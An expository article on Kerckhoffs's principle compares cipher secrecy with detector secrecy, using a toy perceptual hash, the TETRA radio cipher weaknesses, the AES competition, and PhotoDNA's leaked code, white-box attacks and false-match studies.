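# Secret Detectors and Open Ciphers: Kerckhoffs's Principle in Cryptography and in Detection Systems

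## Kerckhoffs's principle and what a detector can hide

Kerckhoffs's principle is that a cryptographic system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A key is a short, randomly chosen secret that users can replace without redesigning the system. The design is the algorithm that scrambles a message and restores it. Cryptographers publish the designs of the main ciphers in use today, and only the keys stay secret.

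Detectors are systems that decide whether an input belongs to a class someone wants to catch, such as known images of child sexual abuse, malicious programs or text with a hidden watermark. Their owners often go against Kerckhoffs's principle by hiding the design too, believing that anyone who knows how a detector works can more easily get past it. Partly for that reason, *An Overview of Perceptual Hashing* (Farid, 2021) omits the algorithmic details of several deployed systems, including PhotoDNA, Microsoft's tool for matching known abuse images. Security specialists call reliance on an attacker's ignorance of the design "security through obscurity", usually as a criticism.

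### The rule of 1883 and its version of 1949

In January 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, listed six requirements for a cipher that an army could use for years over the telegraph. The second, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not require secrecy ("qu'il n'exige pas le secret") and must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm ("sans inconvénient tomber entre les mains de l'ennemi"). He also asked for a key that correspondents could remember without written notes and change whenever they liked.

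His reasons were practical. The French army then used a code dictionary, a book for replacing words and phrases with groups of figures or letters. Any officer who carried one into battle could lose it, and one loss would expose everyone's messages, so in effect only commanders-in-chief could write in cipher. Kerckhoffs applied the rule strictly. An Austrian colonel named Fleissner had improved the grille, a pierced metal plate that shows the writer where to put each letter. Kerckhoffs thought the new version looked unbreakable but still rejected it for use in war because it depended on secrecy.

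Kerckhoffs's principle allows a system to depend on the secrecy of its key, but on no other secret. People sometimes read it as a ban on all secrecy, but Kerckhoffs explained in the same article that by "secret" he meant the material part of the system, its tables, dictionaries and machines, and "non la clef proprement dite" (not the key itself).

The principle also does not oblige anyone to publish. Kerckhoffs wanted the army to teach its cipher openly in its schools and did not mind if neighbouring countries copied it, but a system that is safe to publish can still be kept secret. Schneier (2002), in *Secrecy, Security, and Obscurity*, gives the example of the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, which withheld its ciphers to deny its enemies the benefit of its expertise, not because the ciphers needed the protection. The case for publishing is that outsiders find mistakes. Schneier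 could not think of any cryptographic system developed in secret that cryptographers had not found flaws in once it became public. TETRA, a radio standard for police and emergency services, has since become another example of such a flawed system.

Hiding the design of a system that already has a sound key can help a little. *Security Through Obscurity*, a post from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, points out that obscurity makes an attacker work harder, and that the probing needed to get past it may expose the attacker. The post objects to secrecy as the main protection, because little protection remains once the secret is out.

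In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the mathematician Claude Shannon assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used". Cryptographers now shorten this to "the enemy knows the system" and call it Shannon's maxim, the best-known form of Kerckhoffs's principle. Shannon defended the assumption as "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because users of even an entirely new system have to expect the enemy to work it out eventually.

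### Why a key makes a good secret

A key is random, so its owner can calculate what it costs to guess. A 128-bit key amounts to 128 coin tosses, which gives $2^{128}$, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, possible keys. An attacker who tries them one after another needs half that number on average, $1.7 \times 10^{38}$ attempts. Suppose the attacker has a billion computers and each tests a billion keys a second. Together they get through $10^{18}$ keys a second, and the search takes $1.7 \times 10^{20}$ seconds, or about 5.4 trillion years. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old. (The sum assumes that the cipher offers no shortcut, and the way to find out is to let other people attack the design.)

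The computer scientist Ed Felten pointed out in a comment under the CERIAS post that one can state exactly the odds that an adversary guesses a random key, but there is no way to quantify the odds that the adversary guesses the algorithm. Shannon's framework does allow a rough comparison in simple cases, because he treated the enemy's uncertainty about the type of cipher as part of the key. If the enemy thinks three types are equally likely, hiding the choice adds about 1.6 bits. Hiding a choice among a thousand equally likely types adds about ten bits, which is little compared with a 128-bit key.

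A key is also easy to replace. If one leaks, its owners can generate 128 new random bits and share them, which takes minutes on a modern network. If security depends on a secret design and the design leaks, they need a new algorithm, new analysis of it, and new software or equipment for every user. Kerckhoffs was less optimistic about changing keys than his modern readers are. He thought the ability essential but called it a deceptive advantage, because an army on a long campaign would not manage it reliably. Some officers of his day argued that a cipher only had to resist attack for three or four hours, because an order was not useful for longer. He answered that reports from a besieged town stay valuable for longer, and that an enemy who has broken one message can instantly read every later one sent under the same key.

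*Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) draws a lesson from the 1883 list that applies beyond ciphers: every secret in a security system is a possible point of failure, so a designer should have few secrets and make them easy to replace.

### A detector in four numbers

Many detectors of known images use a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint meant to stay nearly the same when someone changes an image without making it look different. The hashes that programmers use to check files don't work for this, because changing a single pixel gives a completely different result. Farid explains perceptual hashing with the average colours of 36 blocks of a picture, but four blocks and their brightness are enough to show the steps.

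Cut a black-and-white photograph into quarters and average the brightness of the pixels in each, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A landscape with a bright sky over dark ground might give 200, 180, 90 and 60. Those four numbers are the hash. The owner of the detector stores them in a reference list, the collection of fingerprints of known material. When a new picture arrives, the detector computes its four averages $b_1, \dots, b_4$ and measures how far they lie from the stored averages $a_1, \dots, a_4$:

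$$d = \sqrt{(a_1-b_1)^2 + (a_2-b_2)^2 + (a_3-b_3)^2 + (a_4-b_4)^2}$$

It declares a match if $d$ is below a threshold, which in this example is 10.

| New picture | Four averages | Distance $d$ | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same photograph, recompressed | 201, 179, 91, 60 | 1.7 | Yes |
| The same photograph, 8 levels darker throughout | 192, 172, 82, 52 | 16 | No |
| A different, harmless landscape | 205, 172, 96, 52 | 13.7 | No |
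| Four flat grey squares | 200, 180, 90, 60 | 0 | Yes |

The hash works as intended on the recompressed copy. The darker copy is an example of evasion, which means changing an item that should be caught so that the detector passes it. The change of eight levels is about 3 per cent of the scale, and a viewer would hardly notice it. The grey squares are a forged match, a harmless item made to trigger the detector. They look nothing like a landscape, but the detector compares only four averages, and those are identical. Some matches between different images are unavoidable, because four numbers from 0 to 255 allow about 4.3 billion hashes and there are vastly more possible photographs.

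Real perceptual hashes are harder to fool. Farid next averages the differences between neighbouring pixels instead of their brightness, so darkening the whole image evenly does not change the summary. The method still uses a short summary, a distance and a threshold.

### What the owner can keep back

A detector's owner can hide its design, its parameters (the adjustable numbers, such as the weights of a trained model), its threshold and its reference list. The owner can also stop outsiders from submitting test items, or let them submit items without telling them the results.

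*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives two tests for whether a defender may reasonably rely on a secret. The defender should be able to generate a new secret efficiently if the old one leaks, and an attacker who can query the system should learn nothing about the secret from the answers. A random secret can still fail the second test, as in the paper's example of a defence that adds the same random vector to every output of a neural network. In the simplest case of a single score, an attacker who expects 0.70 and sees 0.83 can subtract to find the secret, 0.13.

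| Hidden item | Can the owner replace it easily? | What can queries reveal? |
|---|---|---|
| Design | No. A new hash also means new fingerprints for all the reference material | How the detector behaves, which may be all an attacker needs |
| Parameters | In part. A trained model needs retraining, often on much the same data | Enough, in some cases, to build an imitation |
| Threshold | Yes, but only a few settings are useful | Roughly where the verdict changes |
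| Reference list | No. The material to be caught dictates most of the entries | Whether a given item is on it |
| Query access | The owner can close or limit it at once | Does not apply |
| Feedback | The owner can delay, blur or stop it | Does not apply |

The threshold is a weak secret, although it looks most like a key because changing it takes seconds. Moving it far lets too much through or flags too many innocent items, so few settings are workable. Fifty workable settings would amount to less than six bits on Shannon's scale. The reference list is also a weak secret, because a person who holds a widely circulated abuse image can assume that its fingerprint is on the list.

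Query access and feedback are different because restricting them limits how fast an attacker can learn, much as a bank machine limits guessing by keeping the card after three wrong codes. An owner can tighten these limits without changing the detector. They fail where the detector has to run on the attacker's own device, or where its ordinary operation reveals the result, as when a sender can see that the filter blocked an upload.

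The result of any experiment depends on what access the attacker had. With white-box access, the attacker knows the detector's design and parameters. With output access, the attacker can compute hashes or scores for any chosen item without knowing how the detector produces them. With verdict access, the attacker sees only whether the detector caught an item. Many papers call both output access and verdict access "black-box", although output access reveals much more. In the toy example, an evader with output access would see a distance of 16 for the darkened copy, and then 14 or 12 for milder changes. An evader with verdict access would see only "no match" each time, not how close each copy was to the threshold.

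*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes white-box access as the most common setting in work on adversarial robustness and links this choice to Kerckhoffs's principle. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) adds a more practical reason, that the code of many detectors is public and attackers can often infer or steal the rest. Carlini and colleagues note that a defence that survives a white-box attacker will also survive a less informed one, but the reverse does not hold. White-box tests are therefore a good way to find out whether a detector is sound, but they reveal little about how much secrecy protects it. If someone with the code can defeat a detector in an hour, the owner still does not know whether someone who sees only its verdicts would need a day or ten years.

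### Exact goals and approximate ones

Detectors and ciphers have different purposes, and this difference is deeper than the difference in their secrets. The discussion so far has treated a detector as a kind of cipher with an awkward set of secrets.

A cipher has exact goals for both decryption and secrecy. In Shannon's definition, each key $i$ selects an invertible transformation $T_i$ that turns a message $M$ into a cryptogram $E = T_i M$. The holder of the key can therefore recover every message exactly as $M = T_i^{-1}E$, including messages the designer did not anticipate. Shannon called secrecy perfect when an enemy who intercepts the cryptogram learns nothing about the message, that is, when $P(M \mid E) = P(M)$ for every message. He showed that this is achievable, but only with at least as many keys as messages.

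Everyday ciphers with short keys are designed to meet a weaker but still precise standard. *CIPHR* (2026), a paper on protecting chip designs, gives one version of it. An attacker trying to tell apart two encrypted items should succeed with probability $1/2 + \xi(\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the security parameter, such as the key size, and $\xi(\lambda)$ shrinks to practically nothing as $\lambda$ grows. Everyone agrees on what would count as a break, but no one has proved that the widely used ciphers meet this standard. People trust them because attackers who knew the design have failed for years to break them.

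A detector has no such definition to meet, because no formula states which pictures a person would call the same. Farid describes the aim of perceptual hashing as imitating the human visual system when it compares the content of two pictures, and this imitation is approximate, so it produces errors. In the table above, the harmless landscape lies 13.7 from the reference and the darkened copy of the real target lies 16. A threshold of 20 catches the copy but also flags the landscape, while a threshold of 10 lets both through. No threshold classifies both correctly, because the landscape is closer to the reference than the copy is. Farid warns of the same problem with his larger block hash, in which two landscapes with blue sky over green hills can easily match. He also considers a false match rate of one in 10,000 untenable for a large platform. On a billion uploads a day, that rate would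 produce 100,000 false matches.

Other kinds of detector have the same problem. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) describes systems that learn what normal network traffic looks like and raise an alarm at anything unusual. The owner wants to catch intrusions, but some unusual traffic is innocent, so even accurate anomaly detectors often give many false alarms.

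The toy hash's errors would remain if its design were secret. The darkened copy would still be at a distance of 16 and the grey squares at 0. Secrecy would only keep attackers from knowing where to look. A sound cipher has no such weak spots to find, even for an attacker who knows the whole design but not the key.

A key could in principle help a detector by changing which images it gets wrong. Suppose a secret key determined where to cut the photograph into its four pieces. This would hinder a forger, since a picture tuned to match on one set of pieces might not match on another. It would not hinder an evader who makes a copy 8 levels darker throughout, because every piece is then 8 levels darker and the distance is 16 wherever the cuts fall. Replacing the key would also be slow, because the owner would have to recompute every fingerprint from the original images. Organisations that share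 only fingerprints, as they do with abuse material, do not all hold the originals.

Researchers who build keyed detectors allow for attacks like this, in which the attacker never learns the key. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows the full architecture of a defence and lacks only a fixed string of secret bits. The attacker treats the string as a random draw from several plausible distributions and designs inputs under that uncertainty. *Kerckhoffs-Compliant Watermarking for Physical Design IP Protection* (2026) describes a watermark for chip layouts in which everything is public except a key that selects the marked components. An attacker without the key cannot identify those components directly, but can try to infer them from physical features of the layout, or can disturb a large share of the components that might be marked, at the risk of making the chip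 not worth using.

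## TETRA radio encryption: a secret cipher and its publication

TETRA (Terrestrial Trunked Radio) is a two-way radio standard that the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) issued in 1995. Police forces, ambulance crews, armies, railways and power companies in more than 100 countries now use it. Most of the standard was public from the start, but ETSI kept the ciphers secret until 2024. Operators could change their keys, as Kerckhoffs wanted, but for one of the four original ciphers the key gave very little protection against anyone who knew the design.

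### Who could see the ciphers

In the 1990s ETSI gave the work to SAGE, its expert group on security algorithms, which included government employees. According to Crypto Museum's *TEA2*, the Dutch company Philips Crypto developed one of the ciphers for SAGE in 1996 and 1997, and other SAGE members evaluated it. All four ciphers take an 80-bit key.

| Cipher | Intended users |
|---|---|
| TEA1 | Commercial and general use worldwide, including pipelines, railways and power grids |
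| TEA2 | Police, emergency services and military in Europe |
| TEA3 | The same kinds of user outside Europe |
| TEA4 | Commercial and general use, but few adopted it |

Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023) explain in *All cops are broadcasting* that ETSI released the specifications only to "bona fide" manufacturers who signed a non-disclosure agreement. ETSI kept a register of these manufacturers, restricted copying, and required them to protect finished radios against reverse engineering. For TEA2, even a company that repaired or destroyed the equipment needed a licence. An electricity company that bought TEA1 radios could not inspect the cipher it relied on.

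### How TEA1 shortens its key

Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, of the Dutch security consultancy Midnight Blue, defeated the protections around the encrypted software in an ordinary Motorola radio. They recovered TEA1, TEA2, TEA3 and the algorithms that radios use to authenticate themselves. They told the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre in December 2021 and went public in the summer of 2023. They also learned that researchers at Ruhr University Bochum had already received TEA1 and TEA2 from an anonymous source and had noticed the same weakness in TEA1, but did not intend to publish.

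The TEA ciphers are stream ciphers. Each generates a long run of bits, called the keystream, from the key and a counter that advances with time. The radio combines the keystream with the message bit by bit, and the receiver generates the same keystream and removes it. TEA2 and TEA3 load the 80-bit key into an 80-bit register. TEA1 has a register of only 32 bits, so it first compresses the key to 32 bits, and the keystream depends only on those bits and the counter.

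The effect resembles a lock with ten dials that works out a four-digit number from their positions and opens whenever that number is right. The dials have ten billion settings, but a burglar has only 10,000 numbers to try. In TEA1 the number of different keys that lead to each register value is

$$\frac{2^{80}}{2^{32}} = 2^{48} \approx 281 \text{ trillion}$$

and all of them produce the same keystream. An attacker can ignore the key and search for the register value.

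Meijer and colleagues tried every value in about 52 seconds on one Nvidia GTX 1080, a graphics card for computer games. An attacker needs to know the design and record some radio traffic, but doesn't have to transmit anything. The exhaustive search always finds the right value, and it can decrypt old recordings as well as live conversations. Using results from several radio channels and seven more minutes of computing, the researchers recovered the full 80-bit key, which works across the whole network. At the speed of the first search, trying all $2^{80}$ keys would have taken $52 \times 2^{48}$ seconds, or about 460 million years.

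Newer hardware is much faster. In *GPU Assisted Brute Force Cryptanalysis of GPRS, GSM, RFID, and TETRA*, Tezcan and Leander (2025) tested about 28 billion TEA3 keys a second on an RTX 4090 gaming card. The table applies that speed to several key lengths. The results are only a rough guide for other ciphers, although the same card tests AES keys at nearly the same rate.

| Effective key | Number of keys | Time to try them all on one card |
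|---|---|---|
| 32 bits (TEA1) | 4.3 billion | 0.15 seconds |
| 56 bits | $7.2 \times 10^{16}$ | 30 days |
| 80 bits (TEA3) | $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ | 1.4 million years |
| 128 bits (AES) | $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ | $4 \times 10^{20}$ years |

To search all of TEA3's keys in a year, an attacker would need 1.36 million of these cards. At a launch price of about $1,600 each, they would cost about $2.2 billion, not including electricity. Tezcan and Leander think an 80-bit key is safe from this attack today but unlikely to stay safe, and they advise against using TEA3.

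The weakness in TEA1 was one of five vulnerabilities that the Dutch team reported. Another was in the scheme that hides which radio a message is for. The scheme relies on a 64-bit secret, but someone who knows the algorithm can recover it in about $2^{40}$ steps, which took 16 seconds on the same card. A third affects every TETRA cipher. An attacker with a false base station strong enough to drown out the real one can make a radio reuse an old keystream. This flaw was in the public part of the standard, and Meijer and colleagues suspect that the secrecy around the rest had discouraged researchers from looking.

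### ETSI's defence and its change of policy

Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs the ETSI committee responsible for TETRA, defended the standard to the journalist Kim Zetter in Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*. He would not call the shortened key a backdoor. He said a cipher with 80 bits of real strength would not have been exportable in the 1990s, and he thought 32 bits had probably been enough to resist a brute-force search 25 years earlier.

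The export rules explain why TEA1 was weak, but not why customers believed it had an 80-bit key. Alich, Askeland and colleagues point out in *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* that a key openly described as 32-bit would have satisfied the regulators just as well. Murgatroyd answered that manufacturers knew the real length and that customers were responsible for checking that a system was secure enough for them. He agreed that this was difficult with a private algorithm.

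His claim about the 1990s is weak too. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that had cost less than $250,000. TEA1 has about 17 million times fewer possibilities. Crypto Museum, a website on the history of cipher equipment, also shows a laptop from 1998 breaking TEA1.

Murgatroyd knew of no attacks on TETRA, but when Zetter pressed him, he conceded that an intelligence agency would not announce one. At least one government seems to have known about the short key long before the public did. Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023) cites a leaked 2006 American diplomatic cable about the sale of Italian TETRA radios to Iran. The cable described the encryption as "less than 40-bits". The secrecy hid the weakness from the radios' users, while foreign officials could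 discuss it.

Murgatroyd said the designs were kept secret because governments had strongly recommended it on grounds of national security. ETSI had already designed three replacement ciphers, TEA5, TEA6 and TEA7, and was keeping those secret too. Murgatroyd acknowledged that ETSI could publish them if it chose. When Zetter said that TETRA owed its reputation to obscurity, he replied that obscurity was "also a way of maintaining security".

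ETSI reversed this policy within months. At a meeting in October 2023, operators, manufacturers, users and governments reached full consensus on publishing all seven ciphers, as ETSI (2023) announced that November. Critical Comms' *ETSI agrees to release TETRA algorithms to the public domain* explains the decision: secrecy had been normal in the early 1990s, but governments now protect their own networks with public algorithms, and open scrutiny allows people to find and fix flaws before a cipher is widely used.

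### What outsiders found next

Alich and colleagues carried out the first detailed public study of TEA3. They chose it partly because Meijer and colleagues had noticed that its substitution table, which replaces each byte with another, oddly gives the same output for two different inputs and never produces one of the possible outputs. Zetter had quoted an unnamed cryptographer who thought this "absolutely reeks of a deliberate backdoor" and expected someone to publish an attack within six months or a year.

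The study also found that TEA3's 80-bit key register splits into two 40-bit parts, so its contents repeat after roughly $2^{40}$ steps, when a better design could have reached $2^{80}$. This would allow an attack on about three-quarters of all keys if the cipher's counter were at least 32 bits long, but the counter is only 29 bits long. Alich and colleagues found no practical way to break TEA3, and neither they nor the UK government's cryptographers, whom Murgatroyd had consulted, could turn the faulty table into an attack. Alich's team did find a clear error in the instructions for preparing the counter in ETSI's published specification, and had to rely on the Dutch team's reconstructed code instead.

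The new ciphers are stronger in some respects. All three take a 192-bit key and generate the keystream with Rijndael, the algorithm behind AES. TEA6 has another substitution table with a repeated output, which reduces the work of guessing its key by nine bits, but the search remains infeasible. TEA7, the successor to TEA1 for commercial users, has only 56 bits of effective strength. ETSI has again weakened a cipher, but buyers can now find this out before choosing it.

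In August 2025 the Dutch team turned to end-to-end encryption, an optional second layer between the radios at each end of a call. Murgatroyd had recommended it to users who needed high security. Meijer and colleagues had suggested it in 2023 as a remedy for the flaws they found, but warned that they could not vouch for products they could not inspect. They have since extracted one such product from a radio made by Sepura. The Hacker News' *Radio Encryption Flaws* (2025) reports that it starts with a 128-bit AES key, but that one version reduces the effective key to 56 bits. On the rough figures above, a single card would need at most a month to find that key. ETSI responded that the end-to-end layer, which an industry association had produced, was not part of the TETRA standard. Heise's *Digital public authority radio* adds that non-disclosure agreements had kept this design from public review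 too.

The same research showed that TEA1 can also endanger users of other ciphers. Some networks support several ciphers with a single network key. If TEA1 is among them, an attacker can recover the key through TEA1 and then read traffic protected by TEA2 or TEA3. The team also found that ETSI's earlier fix for the repeated keystream did not work. The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the new flaws.

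### The competition that chose AES

The cipher that ETSI held up as its model was instead chosen through a public competition. In 1997 NIST, the American standards agency, invited cryptographers from any country to propose a replacement for DES, the government's ageing cipher with a 56-bit key. It received 21 designs, of which 15 met the formal requirements, and in August 1998 it presented those 15 and asked the public to try to break them.

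Many of the attackers were rival entrants, who had good reason to look for weaknesses. A group that included designers of two competing ciphers, Twofish and Serpent, worked out an attack on Deutsche Telekom's entry, MAGENTA, during the conference at which its designers presented it. Vincent Rijmen, co-designer of Rijndael, helped find a weakness in another entry, LOKI97. In August 1999 NIST cut the field to five: MARS, RC6, Rijndael, Serpent and Twofish. Nobody had broken any of them in full, so NIST compared their safety margins, their speed and how well they ran on different equipment. It chose Rijndael in October 2000 and made it the Advanced Encryption Standard a year later. Cryptographers have attacked it ever since. In 2011 Andrey Bogdanov, Dmitry Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger found a method that reduces the search for a 128-bit key from $2^{128}$ steps to about $2^{126}$, which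 is still far too many to carry out.

The timing of the review made a large difference to how much disruption it caused. Deutsche Telekom lost a competition when MAGENTA was broken, but no user had to change anything, whereas TEA1 had been protecting pipelines and power grids for about 25 years before it was broken. Any repair would make TEA1 incompatible with existing radios, and Meijer and colleagues warn that moving a network to another cipher means updating or replacing every device, with no secure transition period. Publication also removes the harm from a leak, since anyone who extracts AES from a phone could have got the same algorithm free from NIST.

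Publishing a design does not guarantee that anyone will study it. TETRA's repeated keystream went unreported for decades, even though the relevant documents were public. The radios needed to test an attack based on it were hard to obtain. NIST attracted reviewers by running a contest that many of the world's best cryptographers wanted to win.

### Secret ciphers as an extra layer

Kerckhoffs's principle still allows a government to hide a cipher that would be safe in the open, and some have done so successfully. The NSA designed and classified Skipjack, a cipher with an 80-bit key. In 1993 the US government let five outside cryptographers examine the design, and they reported that its strength did not depend on secrecy. After the government declassified it in 1998, Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir found an attack on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling. The full version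 has not been broken, though it has little margin, so Skipjack is nearly an exception to Schneier's remark about systems developed in secret. NIST has since withdrawn it because an 80-bit key is now too short.

TEA2 is a similar case. Meijer and colleagues found no serious weakness in the cipher, so its users had secrecy in addition to a working key. Murgatroyd said that British users always added end-to-end encryption on top of it. An enemy therefore had to obtain the secret design, break a sound cipher and then get through another layer of encryption. The first step can be difficult. Midnight Blue needed several exploits and an attack that measured tiny differences in a processor's timing.

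This arrangement suits an agency that employs excellent cryptographers and controls the equipment, since it can review its own ciphers to learn how strong they are and keep them out of other people's hands. TETRA manufacturers sold millions of radios around the world, and Meijer and colleagues argue that hiding a design under those conditions always fails in the end. TEA1's customers also did not know how strong the cipher was. Even a government with its own classified ciphers can use a public one, and since 2003 the United States has allowed AES with 192-bit or 256-bit keys to protect top-secret information.

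## PhotoDNA: a secret image-matching function, 2009 to 2026

PhotoDNA is a perceptual hash that Microsoft developed with the computer scientist Hany Farid to find known images of child sexual abuse. Microsoft put it into service in 2009 and has never published the algorithm. By the end of 2021, outsiders could compute its hashes with leaked code, and in March 2026 three Belgian researchers released the first mathematical description.

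### What PhotoDNA does and who uses it

PhotoDNA works on the same principle as the toy hash of four averages but produces more numbers. Martin Steinebach of Fraunhofer SIT, a German research institute, pieced together a probable outline of the function from papers by its creators, a Microsoft presentation and a leaked copy of the software. According to *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* (Steinebach, 2024), the function shrinks a picture to a small greyscale version, divides it into 36 overlapping blocks and records how strongly the brightness changes in four directions within each block. That gives 36 × 4 = 144 numbers from 0 to 255, or 1,152 bits.

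PhotoDNA can only recognise images that somebody has already identified as illegal. In 2008 Microsoft invited Farid to a yearly meeting of technology companies that had failed for five years to agree on how to remove abuse images. Farid wrote in the 2021 annual report of the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, that looking only for known images was more limited in scope but technically feasible.

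Microsoft first used PhotoDNA on its Bing search engine and its SkyDrive storage service. Facebook adopted it in 2010, Twitter in 2011 and Google in 2016. Microsoft licenses it for free, and the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2023) states that more than 150 organisations use it. One of them, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, uses it in a program that searches the web for abuse images.

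Most American reports of abuse images go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). Farid (2019), in *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers*, his written testimony to a US House committee, credited PhotoDNA with more than 95 per cent of the nearly 18 million reports NCMEC received in 2018. NCMEC had received slightly more than 100,000 reports in 2010, and it received more than 20 million in 2020.

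The public knew what PhotoDNA was for and roughly how it worked, but Microsoft kept secret its exact steps, distance measure and match threshold.

### Farid's case for secrecy

Farid writes that open-source code lets more researchers improve a hash, but that an adversary who knows how the hash works can evade it more easily. PhotoDNA was designed to run on a company's own servers, which hash each picture when it arrives. The user never receives the program or the hash, and learns at most that the company has blocked the picture or closed the account.

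Server-side matching therefore limits an evader to verdict access and makes that access dangerous to use. Finding out by trial and error which altered copies get through requires uploading illegal images, and each copy that the system detects may lead to a report to the authorities with the uploader's account details.

Farid recognised that this protection would weaken if companies moved the hashing to users' phones, as some people proposed for encrypted messaging. The software would then be on billions of devices, and somebody might reverse-engineer it. As a partial remedy, he suggested that the phone do only the first part of the calculation and the server finish it, so that no phone held the whole algorithm. He also suggested running several hashes with different weaknesses side by side. Even if their designs were public, an evader would have to defeat all of them at once.

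The server argument was already weaker than it looked, because PhotoDNA also ran outside Microsoft's servers. Other companies used it, and Steinebach notes that it is part of forensic tools such as Griffeye, which investigators run on their own computers. Each additional copy increased the risk of a leak, as with TETRA's ciphers.

### Leaked code in 2021, a full description in 2026

*Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, by Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, reports that several leaks gave researchers working copies of the function. The leaked code is executable, so anyone who has it can compute hashes, but it doesn't reveal the design. In December 2021 the researcher Anish Athalye published a neural network that partly reconstructed pictures from their PhotoDNA hashes. The code was therefore in circulation by then at the latest, about twelve years after PhotoDNA went into service.

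The leak mattered a great deal to evaders because anyone with the code could measure the distance between two pictures as often as they liked, without sending anything to a company that might report them.

The design itself stayed hidden for another four years. Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026), in *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, give a mathematical description of what they call "Alleged PhotoDNA", a function whose outputs are identical to PhotoDNA's on a large database of test images. They then used the description to attack both their own version and the real one. They could:

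- make two different pictures with exactly the same hash
- make a harmless picture match the hash of a chosen target
- change a picture so that it looks the same but its hash is far from the original
- recover the rough shapes in a picture from its hash alone

The attacks succeeded in all or nearly all cases and took seconds or minutes on a personal laptop. The paper is a preprint, but the security news site CyberInsider reported that Microsoft had confirmed that at least some of the attacks affect the version now in use. CyberInsider added that the details had been withheld for safety reasons.

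Deryck and colleagues compare their results with earlier attacks, which took hours on parallel machines and produced only near matches. No full description of PhotoDNA existed before 2026, so the earlier attackers could presumably see only its outputs. The comparison gives a rough idea of how much protection the hidden design still provided after the code leaked. Secrecy made attacks slower and less exact, but an attacker with a few hours and enough computing power could already succeed.

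PhotoDNA has no key to change after a leak. Microsoft can revise the function, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel say that it continually does. But a substantially different hash would make the existing reference lists obsolete, and the IWF's list alone has more than a million entries.

A forged match is harder to exploit than the laptop times suggest, because the forger needs a hash that is on somebody's list, and if a person reviews the match, that person will see a harmless picture. Even then, the forger has wasted the reviewer's time and perhaps got an account suspended in the meantime. Deryck and colleagues are more worried about client-side scanning, where every device might store a large database of hashes. A forger could then take target hashes from a phone, and anyone could try to recover shapes from the hashes of illegal images.

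### Accidental matches among 202,599 faces

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, who wrote the white-box paper with a third researcher, had also studied errors that occur without an attacker. In work published at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, they used the leaked code to measure how often two ordinary, different photographs match by accident. They did not need to know how the function was designed.

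Their main collection was CelebA, a public set of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces. They chose faces because these often appear both in abuse images and in the photographs on most people's phones. They identified at least 4,629 pictures as duplicates or near-duplicates that should match another picture in the set. Then they compared every picture with every other, using the same kind of distance as in the toy hash.

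Microsoft has not disclosed its threshold, so they tried 150 and 175. Steinebach had recommended this range because in his tests it produced no accidental matches and still recognised around 99 per cent of copies after many common kinds of image processing.

| PhotoDNA on unaltered faces | Threshold 150 | Threshold 175 |
|---|---|---|
| False matches (pairs of different pictures) | 1 | 32 |
| Pictures involved | 2 | 64 |
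| Share of distinct pictures involved | 0.001% | 0.03% |
| Pictures hashed before the first false match | about 131,000 | about 25,000 |
| Duplicates matched, out of 4,629 | 3,506 | 3,800 |
| Duplicates missed | 24% | 18% |

The closest false match was at a distance of 144, while Steinebach's first false match was above 200. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel present these results as contradictory, but the size of the tests explains much of the difference. Steinebach compared all the pictures in a set of 2,000 with one another (about 2 million pairs) and roughly 600 randomly chosen pictures from a second set of 160,000 with the rest of that set (about 96 million pairs). Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's study covered nearly 20 billion pairs, about 200 times as many. At a threshold of 175, it found one false match in about 612 million pairs. At that rate, Steinebach's tests would produce 0.16 false matches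 on average, so finding none was the most likely result. He also warned that his experiments were minimal compared with practical use.

The two studies also counted missed matches differently. Steinebach made his own copies by compressing and resizing pictures, so he knew that each pair came from the same photograph. The 4,629 duplicates in CelebA include identical pictures and pictures with a different colour filter, but also separate photographs of a person in almost the same pose. PhotoDNA is meant to find copies of a known image, so missing a separate photograph is not clearly a failure. The 24 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how many altered copies PhotoDNA misses, although it shows that the function often fails to match pictures that people would call the same.

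Using faces also affected the results. Neither PhotoDNA nor Apple's hash produced any false matches in a comparison set of pictures without people. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel acknowledge that CelebA is narrow, consisting mostly of celebrities facing the camera, more than 70 per cent of them white. They asked organisations that hold abuse material about testing the functions on it, but had received no positive reply when they submitted the paper. They say their PhotoDNA results are accurate for the version now deployed and that they are in constructive discussions with Microsoft.

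### The same test on NeuralHash

Apple designed NeuralHash in 2021 to check photographs on users' devices. It uses a neural network to reduce each picture to a 96-bit hash. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel ran it on the same 202,599 faces. They also ran it on four blurred versions of the set, because people who share abuse images sometimes blur faces to hide someone's identity. In this test they counted only pictures with exactly the same hash.

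| NeuralHash test set | False matches | Pictures involved | Pictures hashed before the first false match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered faces | 12 | 24 | about 70,000 |
| Light blur | 12 | 25 | about 38,000 |
| Blur on the face only | 6 | 12 | about 70,000 |
| Medium blur | 126 | 260 | about 6,200 |
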